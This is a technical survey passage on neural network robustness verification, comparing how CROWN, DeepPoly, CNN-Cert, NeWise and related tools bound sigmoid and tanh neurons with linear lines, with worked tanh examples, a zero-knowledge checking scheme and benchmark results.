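Boopathy and colleagues attribute CNN-Cert's better certificates on smooth activations to "more accurate linear bounds" than CROWN's. In their derivation, they give no formula for these bounds and write only that the slopes and intercepts "can be chosen appropriately" from l and u.

The code repository that Boopathy and colleagues released names two files that contain the main bounding functions, but its instructions do not explain how CNN-Cert chooses its lines either. Its owner archived the repository in July 2024. Later work gives only indirect evidence. Xiao and colleagues credit CNN-Cert with the lines of least area for ReLU, but credit another verifier, VeriNet, with those for sigmoid and tanh. This suggests that CNN-Cert's lines for sigmoid and tanh do not minimise the area. Only the source code could show which rule CNN-Cert uses.

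Xiao and colleagues built a verifier, Ti-Lin, on CNN-Cert's framework with new lines. Ti-Lin uses the value m that the neuron receives when the image is unperturbed. If m is positive or zero, the upper line is the tangent at m, unless that tangent passes below the left end point. In that case, Ti-Lin uses the tangent through the left end point or the chord, as CROWN does. If m is negative, Ti-Lin applies the same idea to the lower line. Researchers who label an experiment "CNN-Cert" therefore need to specify which lines they used.

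### One tanh neuron with a range from −1 to 2

Consider a tanh neuron whose input lies between −1 and 2. Its output lies between tanh(−1) = −0.762 and tanh(2) = 0.964. The curve has slope 0.420 at the left end and 0.071 at the right end, so DeepPoly uses slope 0.071 for both lines:

lower: 0.071y − 0.691

upper: 0.071y + 0.823

DeepPoly's two lines are parallel and 1.514 apart vertically, so they enclose an area of 4.54 over the width of 3. Two horizontal lines at the lowest and highest outputs would enclose 5.18, so DeepPoly's lines remove only about 12% of that area.

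CROWN's upper line touches the curve at 0.458 and has slope 0.816. Its lower line touches at −0.770 and has slope 0.582:

lower: 0.582y − 0.199

upper: 0.816y + 0.055

The gap between the two lines grows from 0.019 at y = −1 to 0.723 at y = 2. It is 0.371 at the midpoint and the interval is 3 wide, so the area between the lines is 1.11, about a quarter of DeepPoly's.

| Quantity | DeepPoly | CROWN |
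|---|---|---|
| Slope of lower line | 0.071 | 0.582 |
| Slope of upper line | 0.071 | 0.816 |
| Enclosed area | 4.54 | 1.11 |
| Lowest point of lower line | −0.762 | −0.781 |
| Highest point of upper line | 0.964 | 1.687 |

DeepPoly's lines stay within the true output range, while CROWN's upper line reaches 1.69 at y = 2, where tanh is 0.96. CROWN's lines are closer together than DeepPoly's at every input, but its upper line is above DeepPoly's when y is greater than about 1.03. Neither tool's upper line is tighter over the whole range, and the weights around the neuron determine which tool bounds the network's output more tightly.

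Several other tangents are valid upper lines for this neuron. Moving the tangent point to the right lowers the line at y = 2 and raises it at y = −1:

| Tangent point | Height at y = −1 | Height at y = 2 | Area between line and curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.458 (CROWN) | −0.762 | 1.687 | 0.497 |
| 0.5 (midpoint) | −0.718 | 1.642 | 0.495 |
| 1 | −0.078 | 1.182 | 0.764 |
| 2 (DeepPoly) | 0.752 | 0.964 | 1.683 |

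CROWN's upper line leaves almost the least possible area between itself and the curve, although its rule for ranges that contain zero does not minimise this area directly. Some later verifiers use optimisation to choose the tangent point.

Most of DeepPoly's area, 2.86 of the 4.54, lies below the curve. Its lower line starts at the left end point with slope 0.071, while the curve's slope there is 0.420. On this range, the tangent at −1 would also be a valid lower line and would reduce the total area to 2.97. It is higher than DeepPoly's line everywhere except at the end point they share, and it stays within the output range. But the tangent at the left end point l is not always valid. If the range ran from −0.1 to 2, the tangent would reach 1.98 at the right end, far above the curve. DeepPoly uses the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two end points, which is valid on every range, so it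 doesn't need to check whether its line crosses the curve.

The areas are the same for a sigmoid neuron with a range from −2 to 4, because sigmoid is tanh at twice the width and half the height.

### The effect of range width

On a narrow range, tanh is nearly straight and both tools' lines follow it closely. Between −0.1 and 0.2, DeepPoly's lines both have slope 0.961 and are 0.0087 apart vertically, so the area between them is 0.0026. CROWN's upper line has slope 0.998 and its lower line 0.990, and the area between them is 0.0003. The difference between the two tools' areas has fallen from 3.43 to 0.0023.

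In relative terms the difference has grown. DeepPoly's area is about eight times CROWN's on the narrow range and about four times on the wide one. The approximation tanh(y) ≈ y − y³/3, which is accurate near zero, shows why the ratio does not approach 1. On a range from −s to 2s, it gives

DeepPoly's area ≈ 27s⁴

CROWN's area ≈ 27s⁴/8

Halving the range therefore divides both areas by about 16 and leaves their ratio near 8. At s = 0.1 the formulas give 0.0027 and 0.0003, close to the exact values.

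If a narrow range lies entirely on one side of zero, both areas shrink with the cube of its width. DeepPoly's area is about twice the area from the midpoint tangent, since both tools use the same chord and differ only in the tangent.

A ratio of areas can therefore exaggerate a difference that hardly affects the bounds. DeepPoly's gap is about 3% of the neuron's output range when the input range is −0.1 to 0.2, and 88% when it is −1 to 2. The choice of lines matters most when input ranges are wide, either because ε is large or because looseness has accumulated from earlier layers.

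CROWN's lines sometimes enclose a larger area than DeepPoly's. When the range runs from −0.1 to 4, for example, CROWN's lines enclose 6.13 and DeepPoly's 4.48. CROWN's upper line still passes through the left end point and touches the curve near 0.05, where tanh has a slope of almost 1. At that slope, the line reaches 3.99 at y = 4, while tanh stays below 1. The tangent at the midpoint, 1.95, would also be a valid upper line, and with CROWN's lower line it would reduce the area to 2.09. A rule that allowed this tangent would be more accurate than CROWN's on such ranges. CNN-Cert may gain some of its reported improvement in this way, but this is not stated in its documentation.

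Under both rules, a tiny change in the pre-activation bounds can also change the lines abruptly if the range starts to include zero. When u is 2 and l moves from just above zero to just below it, DeepPoly's lower line switches from the chord to the nearly flat line with slope 0.071, and the area doubles from 0.82 to 1.65. For CROWN with midpoint tangents, the upper line switches from the tangent at 1 to the tangent at a point near zero, and the area rises from 0.56 to 1.04.

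### Checking a line at four points

An upper line is valid if it lies above the curve at every point of the range, but on an S-shaped curve a verifier only has to check four points. *Certified but Private* (2026) uses this fact in PANDA, a system designed to let the owner of a network prove its robustness without revealing the weights. PANDA relies on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

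An upper line h with slope a is valid on the range from l to u if the gap h(y) − σ(y) is never negative there. The smallest gap must occur either at an end point or where the gap's slope is zero, which means σ′(y) = a. The curve's slope is greatest at y = 0 and takes each positive value below that maximum exactly twice, at a point z₁ < 0 and a point z₂ > 0. The smallest gap can therefore occur only at l, u, z₁ or z₂, so the line is valid if it is on or above the curve at whichever of these points lie in the range. By the same argument, a lower line is valid if it is on or below the curve at those points.

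On the range from −1 to 2, CROWN's upper line for tanh has slope 0.816, and the curve has the same slope at −0.458 and 0.458. The gap between the line and the curve is 0 at −1, 0.109 at −0.458, 0 at 0.458 and 0.723 at 2. None of these is negative, so the line passes. If a program wrongly used the chord as the upper line, both end points would still pass, with a gap of 0. The chord has slope 0.575, which the curve has at −0.778 and 0.778. The check at 0.778 rejects the chord because it lies 0.390 below the curve there.

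Three points are enough for any single line. For an upper line, z₁ is redundant because the gap has a local maximum there, so the gap can't be smallest at z₁ unless z₁ is also an end of the range. For a lower line, z₂ is redundant instead.

PANDA can't use the test directly. It would have to reveal whether z₁ and z₂ lie to the left of the range, inside it or to the right, and this would leak information about l and u, which depend on the secret weights. *Certified but Private* therefore replaces the case distinction with conditions that are the same for every neuron. For an upper line, these are

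h(l) ≥ σ(l), h(u) ≥ σ(u), h(z₁) ≥ σ(z₁)

(u − z₂)(h(z₂) − σ(z₂)) ≥ 0

The product condition requires the line to be on or above the curve at z₂ if z₂ is to the left of u, and on or below it if z₂ is to the right of u. This rejects some valid lines, such as one that is far above the curve and whose z₂ is to the right of u. *Certified but Private* proves that CROWN's lines always pass. DeepPoly's lines for sigmoid and tanh pass too. For example, when its upper line is the tangent at u, z₂ equals u and the product is zero.

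Because checking a line is much easier than finding one, the network's owner runs CROWN, including the binary search for the tangent points, outside the cryptographic proof and then proves only that the resulting lines satisfy the conditions. On MNIST networks with four layers of 1,024 neurons, producing a proof took an average of 327 seconds for sigmoid, 334 for tanh and 226 for ReLU. Checking a proof for either smooth activation took about 14 seconds. In the tests, PANDA confirmed every robustness claim that CROWN had certified.

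These tests used versions of the cryptographic components that do not hide the weights. *Certified but Private* estimates that versions that hide them would increase the proving time by only a small constant factor. PANDA also rounds all numbers to integers, and its bounds differed from CROWN's by 2.48% on the sigmoid network and 6.33% on the tanh network, compared with 0.01% on the ReLU network of the same size. The paper measures the effect of this rounding but does not prove that a certificate for the rounded network also holds for the original.

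The four-point argument also depends on a program evaluating the activation function reliably at those points. PANDA looks the values up in tables. TorchLean, a project that formalises neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, includes fast polynomial approximations of sigmoid and tanh for use with CROWN. TorchLean's *Supplemental Activation Operators* warns that no theorem proves that these approximations enclose the true functions, and the unconditional soundness proof does not cover bounds that depend on them.

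## Tighter lines do not always give a tighter network bound

For a tanh neuron with a range from −1 to 2, CROWN's lines enclose about a quarter of the area that DeepPoly's enclose, but either tool can give the tighter bound on the network's output. Let y be the neuron's input and h = tanh(y) its output, and suppose the network computes two scores:

f_1 = h

f_2 = h − 0.5y

The second score is possible because y can also reach the output by another route, such as a residual connection.

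An upper bound on either score uses the neuron's upper line. For f_1, both lines are largest at the right end of the range, y = 2, where DeepPoly's gives the true maximum, 0.96, and CROWN's gives 1.69. For f_2, subtracting 0.5y turns DeepPoly's line into −0.429y + 0.823, which has a maximum of 1.25 at y = −1. CROWN's line becomes 0.316y + 0.055, which has a maximum of 0.69 at y = 2. CROWN's bound is therefore much closer to the true maximum of f_2, which is 0.27.

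| Upper line | Bound on h | Bound on h − 0.5y |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly (tangent at 2) | 0.96 | 1.25 |
| CROWN (tangent at 0.458) | 1.69 | 0.69 |
| Tangent at 0.881 | 1.27 | 0.27 |
| True maximum | 0.96 | 0.27 |

The tangent at 0.881 is exact for f_2 because its slope is 0.5, so subtracting 0.5y leaves a flat line at the height of the true maximum. For a general score h − cy, the best upper line is the tangent with slope c, as long as that tangent is valid. On this range, it is valid for c from 0.071 (the slope of DeepPoly's line) to 0.816 (the slope of CROWN's). DeepPoly's line is exact for every c up to 0.071, and CROWN's is exact for every c from 0.816 upwards. The two lines give the same bound when c is about 0.31.

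No single upper line is best for both scores. Any valid line that meets the curve at y = 2 has a slope of at most 0.071, so its bound on f_2 is at least 1.25. But CROWN and DeepPoly use the same lines for every quantity they bound. *Fastened CROWN* (Lyu, Ko and colleagues, 2019) proposes choosing separate lines for each quantity.

Lyu and colleagues also proved that backward substitution finds the exact optimum of the linear program defined by the neurons' bounding lines, provided each neuron has one line above and one below and the same lines are used throughout. A slower linear programming solver would return the same bound, so a tighter one has to come from a better relaxation.

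### Neurons that rise together and neurons that cancel

The ranking can also reverse when every weight on the neurons' outputs is positive. Suppose a score is the sum of two tanh neurons that both receive y, again between −1 and 2. The true maximum is 1.93. DeepPoly's bound is also 1.93, while CROWN's is 3.37.

If we change only one sign in the layer before the neurons, the second neuron receives −y instead. The two outputs then always cancel, so the score is zero for every input. DeepPoly's bound is 1.51 and CROWN's is 0.72.

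In the first case, both neurons reach their highest output at the same end of the input range, and the bound depends only on how high the upper lines are there. DeepPoly's lines are exact at that end. In the second case, one neuron rises as the other falls, so the bound equals the largest gap between the upper and lower lines. CROWN has the smaller gap, so its bound is better.

### Neuron-wise and network-wise tightness

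*DualApp* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways to compare lines at a single neuron. An upper line is tighter than another if it is lower at every point of the input range, if it encloses less area with the curve, or if it stays closer to the curve's output range. DeepPoly's and CROWN's upper lines for the tanh neuron cross, so the first test cannot rank them. CROWN's line is tighter by area, and DeepPoly's is tighter by output range.

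Only the first test carries over to the network. If one rule's lines lie on or inside another's at every neuron, the second rule allows every combination of neuron values that the first allows, so the first rule's bound on any output is at least as good. When the lines cross, as they do here, neither rule has this guarantee.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, propose judging the lines by the limits they give on the network's output instead. (This is Zhaodi Zhang, not Huan Zhang, who led the CROWN paper.) They call a choice of lines network-wise tightest if no other choice gives a higher lower limit or a lower upper limit on any output over the perturbation ball. They prove that this choice verifies every case any other choice can verify. The two-score example shows that one set of lines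 may not be tightest for all outputs at once, so a verifier may need to optimise each limit separately.

A small sigmoid network in their paper shows the difference. It has two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons that receive x_1 + x_2 and x_1 − x_2, which both range from −2 to 2. The task is to prove that the margin between two scores is always positive.

| Lines | Limits on the margin | Proof |
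|---|---|---|
| Least enclosed area | −0.079 to 6.073 | fails |
| Tangents at the end points | 0.177 to 5.817 | succeeds |
| Network-wise tightest | 0.307 to 5.693 | succeeds |

On this symmetric range, CROWN uses the least-area lines and DeepPoly uses the end-point tangents. DeepPoly's rule therefore completes a proof that CROWN's rule cannot, although DeepPoly's lines enclose a much larger area.

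The published limits fit a margin equal to seven times one hidden output minus the other, which has a true minimum of 0.334. At that minimum, the neuron with weight 7 is at the end of its range and the other is in the middle. The least-area lower line is 0.055 too low at the end point, which becomes an error of 0.39 when multiplied by 7, while the end-point tangent is exact there. The best choice uses the end-point tangent for the neuron with weight 7 and the least-area line for the other.

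### Why the best lines are hard to find

With one hidden layer, the verifier computes the exact range of every hidden neuron. Its lower bound on an output is then a concave function of the bounding lines' slopes and intercepts, so maximising it is a convex problem, which gradient methods handle well.

A second hidden layer removes this property. The slopes of successive layers multiply each other, and the lines in one layer determine the ranges in the next, and therefore which lines are valid there. The problem becomes non-convex, so a search can stop at a choice of lines that no small change improves but that is far from the best.

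The ranges can be a large source of error even on small networks. Wu and colleagues give a sigmoid network with two hidden layers in which one output actually lies between 0.127 and 0.392, but linear bounds give 0.039 to 0.495, a range 72% wider. They point out that lines chosen to fit an overestimated range may fit the neuron's actual range badly. Their tool, DualApp, therefore estimates the actual range from inside, by sampling or gradient descent, and uses this estimate to choose among lines that are valid on the whole of the wider, proved range.

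Zhang and colleagues compared how intermediate ranges develop under VeriNet and DeepCert in two networks with five hidden layers. VeriNet minimises the enclosed area, while DeepCert uses rules based on the slopes at the end points and the slope of the chord. VeriNet certified the larger radius on one network, where its ranges were mostly narrower than DeepCert's. On the other network, DeepCert certified the larger radius and had narrower ranges. The differences grew from layer to layer in both networks.

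### Each neuron-wise rule wins only on some networks

The same paper compares VeriNet, DeepCert and RobustVerifier on 20 sigmoid networks. RobustVerifier derives its lines from a Taylor expansion at the midpoint of the range. For each network, Zhang and colleagues averaged the certified ℓ∞ radius over 100 randomly selected images. VeriNet had the largest average on 13 networks and DeepCert on seven, while RobustVerifier had the smallest on all 20.

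These results show that minimising area does not always give the best certificate, but VeriNet and DeepCert never differ by more than 0.0004, and often by only 0.0001. On a network with six layers of 500 neurons, for example, DeepCert averaged 0.0778 and VeriNet 0.0776.

The comparison did not include DeepPoly, CROWN or CNN-Cert. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which CROWN's and CNN-Cert's lines were looser than VeriNet's and DeepCert's. They also say that CROWN and CNN-Cert both use the tangent at the midpoint as one of their lines, which is a further clue to CNN-Cert's undocumented rule.

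### Where end-point lines are provably best

NeWise, a tool by Zhang and colleagues, makes its upper line meet the curve at the right end point and its lower line meet it at the left. Among the lines that do so, it chooses the ones with the least area. For the tanh neuron between −1 and 2, these are the tangents at the two end points.

NeWise's lines are provably network-wise tightest for an ℓ∞ ball under two conditions. Each input's weights to the first-layer neurons must all have the same sign, and all weights in later layers must be non-negative. Every neuron then reaches its minimum at the same corner of the ball and its maximum at the opposite corner. In later layers, a neuron's minimum is the weighted sum of the previous layer's minimum outputs, plus a constant. Increasing lines that are exact at the end points reproduce this sum exactly in every layer.

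DeepPoly's lines are also increasing and exact at the end points, so the same argument applies. On these networks, DeepPoly's limits on each score equal NeWise's and are exact, apart from rounding. CROWN's upper line can overshoot at the right end point, as it does for f_1.

This case is easy to verify, however, because running the network on the two corner images gives the exact range of every score. The theorem also concerns individual scores rather than the margin between them. For example, if a network outputs h and 0.5y as its two scores, all its weights are positive and DeepPoly bounds each score exactly, but CROWN's bound on their difference is tighter, at 0.69 against DeepPoly's 1.25.

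Zhang and colleagues tested the theorem on 89 networks with non-negative weights, of which 27 used sigmoid, 30 used tanh and 32 used arctan, another S-shaped activation. They trained the networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), with test accuracies of about 90%, 85% and 40% respectively. They reimplemented all the competing rules in Python and used the correctly classified images among the first 100 test images. NeWise had the largest average radius on every network.

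The gain varied widely. On a small convolutional CIFAR-10 network with tanh, NeWise averaged 0.0102 to DeepCert's 0.0101. On an MNIST tanh network with five layers of 100 neurons, NeWise averaged 0.0032 to DeepCert's 0.0012.

NeWise's advantage often grew with depth. On CIFAR-10 sigmoid networks with 100 neurons per layer, its gain over DeepCert was 15% with four layers, 20% with five, 27% with six and 49% with nine. This fits the theory, since NeWise's ranges stay exact while any overshoot in the other tools widens the ranges in later layers. On CIFAR-10 tanh networks of the same width, however, the gain rose from 57% with three layers to 111% with four, then fell to 55% with five.

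The improvement of "up to 251.28%" reported in the abstract is in the standard deviation of the radii across images, not the average. On that network, the average radius rose by 171%, from 0.0016 to 0.0044. The largest gain in average radius across the 89 networks was 208%, over RobustVerifier.

For networks with one hidden layer and weights of both signs, Zhang and colleagues instead used gradient descent to search for the best lines. On a single-filter convolutional MNIST network with sigmoid activations, this gave an average radius of 0.0706, compared with 0.0437 for DeepCert and 0.0435 for VeriNet. The lines chosen by these two neuron-wise rules were therefore far from the best available. The search took 0.56 seconds per image instead of about 0.06.

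### Ordinary networks with mixed weights

Most trained networks have both positive and negative weights and several hidden layers, so neither solvable case applies. Zhang and colleagues ran NeWise on the 20 mixed-weight sigmoid networks from their first comparison and found opposite results for the two types of network.

NeWise had the largest average radius on all 11 convolutional networks. Its average was 0.6% to 6.1% larger than DeepCert's on ten of them, and 36% larger (0.1191 against 0.0878) on the deepest, an eight-layer MNIST network. On all nine fully connected networks, NeWise's average radius was 5% to 12% smaller than those of DeepCert and VeriNet, but it was larger than RobustVerifier's on seven of the nine.

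Zhang and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks are more likely to be monotonic because neurons in a layer share the same weights, but they did not test this explanation. The weights in a shared filter can still be negative, so testing it would require checking the signs of the weights in these networks. The results do agree with the small examples in one respect, which is that lines that are exact at the end points do best when neurons reach their extremes together, while lines that follow the curve more closely in between do better when there is cancellation.

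DeepPoly was not in the experiment, but NeWise's results on the fully connected networks limit how well it could have done. NeWise's lines lie on or inside DeepPoly's for every range, because both meet the curve at the same end points and NeWise's are at least as steep. The ranges NeWise computes are also never wider than DeepPoly's. In the same program, DeepPoly's lines therefore could not certify a larger radius than NeWise's, and would also have done worse than DeepCert and VeriNet on those nine networks. The same reasoning does not apply to CROWN, because its lines cross NeWise's.

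*Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* (2022) still defends area as a guide, arguing that narrowing the region between the lines improves certificates. It defines another standard, "layer-wise tightest", and chooses lines based on each neuron's unperturbed input, as Ti-Lin does. Like NeWise's rule, this approach can be a useful heuristic on ordinary networks even if it is not the best on all of them.

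### The ceiling that all three tools share

Better lines can improve the network bound only up to a limit. Salman and colleagues describe a more general problem in which each activation function lies between a convex function below and a concave function above, either of which may be curved. The tightest such boundaries enclose the smallest convex region that contains the activation curve, and any valid straight line lies on or outside this region. Solving the problem exactly at every layer with these boundaries therefore gives bounds at least as good as any from CROWN, DeepPoly or CNN-Cert.

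For the tanh neuron between −1 and 2, the upper boundary follows CROWN's line from the left end point to 0.458 and then the curve. The lower boundary follows the curve up to −0.770 and then CROWN's lower line to the right end point. The enclosed area is 0.70, compared with 1.11 for CROWN and 4.54 for DeepPoly. These boundaries give both scores in the first example their exact maximum, 0.96 and 0.27, so the two no longer conflict.

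For a single neuron, this convex region gives the exact maximum of any score that is linear in the neuron's input and output. Errors appear when neurons combine because, as Salman and colleagues explain, the relaxation treats each neuron's range separately and discards some of the relationships between neurons in the same layer.

They also prove that a common alternative, the Lagrangian dual of the original verification problem, has the same ceiling. Their result explicitly includes sigmoid and tanh. Getting past the ceiling requires a search or a different kind of relaxation. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) developed one such relaxation, which treats a ReLU together with all the inputs to its weighted sum.

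The tools' bounds can differ even though they share a ceiling. In an appendix, Salman and colleagues write that DeepPoly and CROWN "give numerically identical bounds". This is true for ReLU, apart from ties, but not for the two tools' published sigmoid and tanh rules. On f_1, only DeepPoly reaches the ceiling, and on f_2, both fall short of it by different amounts.

To test how much the ceiling matters in practice, Salman and colleagues solved the optimal problem exactly for a range of ReLU networks, using more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes. They compared the results with those of a greedy method equivalent to Fast-Lin and of attacks that search for adversarial examples.

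On a normally trained MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, at ε = 0.03, attacks caused errors on 20% of the test images. The greedy method failed to rule out errors on 76% of the images, the optimal relaxation on 66%, and an exact solver with a one-hour time limit on 49%. At least 17 of the 66 percentage points therefore came from the relaxation rather than real weaknesses.

In a second test, with ten images per dataset, the smallest perturbation the attacks found was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for normally and adversarially trained MNIST networks. Solving the relaxation exactly did little to close this gap. The ratio was below 1.5 for networks trained to be easy to verify with this type of relaxation. Training can even make a crude relaxation exact. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2020) shows that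 Fast-Lin gives the true answer for some ReLU networks and inputs, even when some neurons' ranges straddle zero.

The theorem establishes that a ceiling exists for sigmoid and tanh, but the ReLU experiment does not show how far the tools are below it or how far it is below the true answer. Both distances could differ from those for ReLU. For a ReLU neuron with inputs between −1 and 2, the lines that CROWN and DeepPoly share enclose 1.5 times the area of the optimal region. For tanh on the same range, CROWN's lines enclose 1.6 times the optimal area and DeepPoly's enclose 6.4 times. Better lines may therefore improve the bound more on tanh networks than the ReLU experiment suggests, especially for DeepPoly, although areas alone cannot predict the gain. The ceiling may also be looser, since more neurons need a relaxation than in a ReLU network.

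## Controlled comparisons and benchmark counts

Published statements about the three tools conflict. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepPoly's bounds as equivalent to those of CROWN and CNN-Cert in the caption of a figure about ReLU networks, where this is correct apart from ties. Later, it says that DeepPoly has "similar precision" to the other two on sigmoid and tanh. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) repeats the equivalence for ReLU networks in a footnote to its results, but attributes the difference between DeepPoly's and CROWN's results to their different relaxations of sigmoid and tanh.

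The formulas show that Shi and colleagues are right about the lines, but experiments are needed to tell whether the precision is similar, because two different sets of lines could still prove about the same number of images robust. The published experiments vary in how much they hold constant.

### CNN-Cert and CROWN on the same networks

Boopathy and colleagues ran CNN-Cert and CROWN on an eight-layer convolutional MNIST network with five filters per layer and 14,560 hidden neurons. They trained a separate version of the network for each activation function. These are the average certified radii:

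| Activation | Distance | CNN-Cert | CROWN | CNN-Cert's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | ℓ∞ | 0.0237 | 0.0237 | 0% |
| Sigmoid | ℓ∞ | 0.0841 | 0.0827 | 2% |
| Sigmoid | ℓ2 | 0.3441 | 0.3381 | 2% |
| Sigmoid | ℓ1 | 0.7319 | 0.7185 | 2% |
| Tanh | ℓ∞ | 0.0124 | 0.0051 | 146% |
| Tanh | ℓ2 | 0.0735 | 0.0215 | 242% |
| Tanh | ℓ1 | 0.1719 | 0.0478 | 260% |
| Arctan | ℓ∞ | 0.0109 | 0.0067 | 62% |
| Arctan | ℓ2 | 0.0677 | 0.0364 | 86% |
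| Arctan | ℓ1 | 0.1692 | 0.0801 | 111% |

The ReLU result acts as a control. Both programs use the same lines there and certify the same radius, so their backward substitution, input regions and radius search must agree closely. The gains on the other activations therefore come from the code that draws lines around smooth curves. The cause could be a better rule, as Boopathy and colleagues say, or a fault in how one program implements its rule, such as a search for the tangent point that stops too early.

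The averages cover only ten images, each tested against one randomly chosen rival class. When Boopathy and colleagues repeated their measurements on two ReLU networks with 100 images, CNN-Cert's average ℓ∞ radius changed by 2% and 3%. A change of that size is as large as the sigmoid gain but much smaller than the tanh gain. One or two images could still account for much of the tanh gain, since an average doesn't show how the radii vary between images.

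The jump from 2% to 260% must come from the weights of the two trained networks, not from the activation function. Since tanh(y) = 2σ(2y) − 1, every tanh network has an equivalent sigmoid network. Its weights are four times as large between hidden layers and twice as large in the first and last layers, and its biases change to match. The conversion only stretches and shifts the activation curve, so chords remain chords and tangents remain tangents. CROWN and DeepPoly therefore certify the same radius for both versions, as does any other tool that applies the same chord-and-tangent rule to both activations.

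One possible explanation is that the sigmoid network's neurons have narrower input ranges. Sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so a chain of seven sigmoid neurons with connecting weights of 1 shrinks a small change by a factor of at least 4^7, or about 16,000. A chain of tanh neurons near zero barely shrinks it. Unless training makes a sigmoid network's weights much larger, its neurons will have narrow input ranges, and most sensible rules give nearly the same lines on narrow ranges. CNN-Cert's ℓ∞ radius is almost seven times as large on the sigmoid network as on the tanh network, which is consistent with this explanation, although a larger radius also widens the ranges.

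The position of the ranges could matter too. Sigmoid outputs are always positive, so the weighted sums in the next layer often lie well away from zero. Tanh outputs can have either sign, so ranges that contain zero are more likely, and the rules can differ most on those ranges. Recording the pre-activation bounds in both networks would test both explanations.

The comparison with CROWN on smooth activations covers only one network per activation, so it doesn't show whether the 2% and 260% figures are typical. On other networks in the same paper, CNN-Cert certifies a larger ℓ∞ radius for tanh than for sigmoid: 0.0170 against 0.0124 on LeNet, a convolutional network, and 0.0274 against 0.0063 on a small residual network.

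### Different rules in one program

Xiao and colleagues removed most of the differences in software by programming every rule they compared into CNN-Cert's framework. Like Boopathy and colleagues, they used ten random test images per network. Their main competitors for Ti-Lin on smooth activations were VeriNet, which minimises the area between the lines, and DeepCert, which chooses lines by comparing slopes. They also tested NeWise, whose lines are exact at the end points of the range. On convolutional MNIST networks with tanh activations, the average ℓ∞ radii were:

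| Network | DeepCert | VeriNet | Ti-Lin | NeWise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, 5 filters | 0.01015 | 0.01010 | 0.01010 | 0.00901 |
| 5 layers, 5 filters | 0.01258 | 0.01257 | 0.01259 | 0.01115 |
| 6 layers, 5 filters | 0.00896 | 0.00822 | 0.00901 | 0.00701 |
| 7 layers, 5 filters | 0.00899 | 0.00904 | 0.00907 | 0.00765 |
| 8 layers, 5 filters | 0.00961 | 0.00965 | 0.00970 | 0.00797 |
| 8 layers, 10 filters | 0.00739 | 0.00744 | 0.00746 | 0.00584 |
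| 8 layers, 20 filters | 0.00507 | 0.00512 | 0.00513 | 0.00372 |

For each of the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms, the radii from DeepCert, VeriNet and Ti-Lin are within 1.5% of one another on every network except the one with six layers. On six CIFAR-10 tanh networks, the three rules give the same ℓ∞ radius to the five decimal places reported.

On the six-layer MNIST network, Ti-Lin's radius is 10% larger than VeriNet's in ℓ∞ and 18% larger in ℓ1. VeriNet also falls behind on the six-layer sigmoid and arctan networks, but not by a comparable amount on any other network. Xiao and colleagues interpret this as a weakness of minimising area. But the drop is absent at five and seven layers, so it could equally come from something particular to the six-layer runs. Repeating them with more images would help decide between these explanations.

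Xiao and colleagues also report a statistical test of Ti-Lin's advantage over DeepCert on MNIST, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸. The p-value reflects how consistently Ti-Lin outperforms DeepCert but does not measure the size of the advantage. The test also treats the results as independent, although many come from measuring the same network with three distances.

In these tables, switching between the lines of DeepCert, VeriNet and Ti-Lin changes the tanh radius by about 1%, whereas the change of lines in the comparison between CNN-Cert and CROWN more than triples it. The likely reason is that DeepCert, VeriNet and Ti-Lin choose very similar lines on most ranges. NeWise's lines are quite different, and so are its radii. On the MNIST tanh networks, Ti-Lin's radius is larger than NeWise's by 12% to 38% in ℓ∞ and 37% to 64% in ℓ1. On the CIFAR-10 tanh networks, it is larger by 1% to 8% in ℓ∞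 and 36% to 42% in ℓ1.

The advantage is probably larger in ℓ1 because all the pixels share one perturbation budget. A perturbation that pushes one first-layer neuron to its limit uses up that budget and leaves most of the others near the middle of their ranges, where NeWise's lines are loose. In an ℓ∞ ball, every pixel can move by ε, so neurons connected to separate parts of the image can all reach the ends of their ranges at once.

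CNN-Cert's gain over CROWN also grows from ℓ∞ to ℓ1, on both tanh and arctan. This suggests that CNN-Cert's undocumented lines fit the middle of the range better than CROWN's. CNN-Cert would get this effect if it used the tangent at the midpoint on lopsided ranges, where CROWN's upper line is loose.

DeepPoly's sigmoid and tanh lines were not tested, but they can never certify a larger radius than NeWise's in the same program, so the NeWise results are an upper bound for them. They would therefore have done worse than Ti-Lin's lines on all 13 tanh networks, in all three distances.

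The sigmoid results are less one-sided. In ℓ∞, NeWise certified a larger radius than Ti-Lin on six of the nine sigmoid networks, by up to 9%. The same change of rule can therefore help on a sigmoid network but hurt on a tanh network of the same design. Xiao and colleagues suggest that sigmoid's positive outputs push a network towards non-negative weights, the case in which NeWise's lines are provably best.

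Xiao and colleagues compare DeepPoly directly with CNN-Cert, but only on ReLU networks with max-pooling. On all 13 networks, DeepPoly certified an ℓ∞ radius 23% to 92% larger than CNN-Cert's. The two tools use the same linear bounds for ReLU, except in ties, so the difference almost certainly comes from their bounds on max-pooling and is not evidence about sigmoid or tanh.

### DeepPoly's own tests on smooth activations

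Singh and colleagues tested DeepPoly on one sigmoid and one tanh network, each with six hidden layers and 3,010 hidden neurons. They trained both on MNIST with adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that an attack has altered. They compared DeepPoly only with DeepZ on these networks.

DeepPoly verified more images than DeepZ on both the sigmoid and tanh networks. On the sigmoid network, DeepZ's results fell sharply from ε = 0.02, and at ε = 0.03 it verified 23% of the correctly classified images, while DeepPoly verified 80%. On the tanh network at ε = 0.015, DeepZ verified 1% and DeepPoly 94%.

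The same group built DeepPoly and DeepZ, so a poor reimplementation of the competitor is unlikely to explain such large differences. The results show that DeepPoly improved greatly on DeepZ on two networks, but not whether it matches CROWN, which Singh and colleagues did not test.

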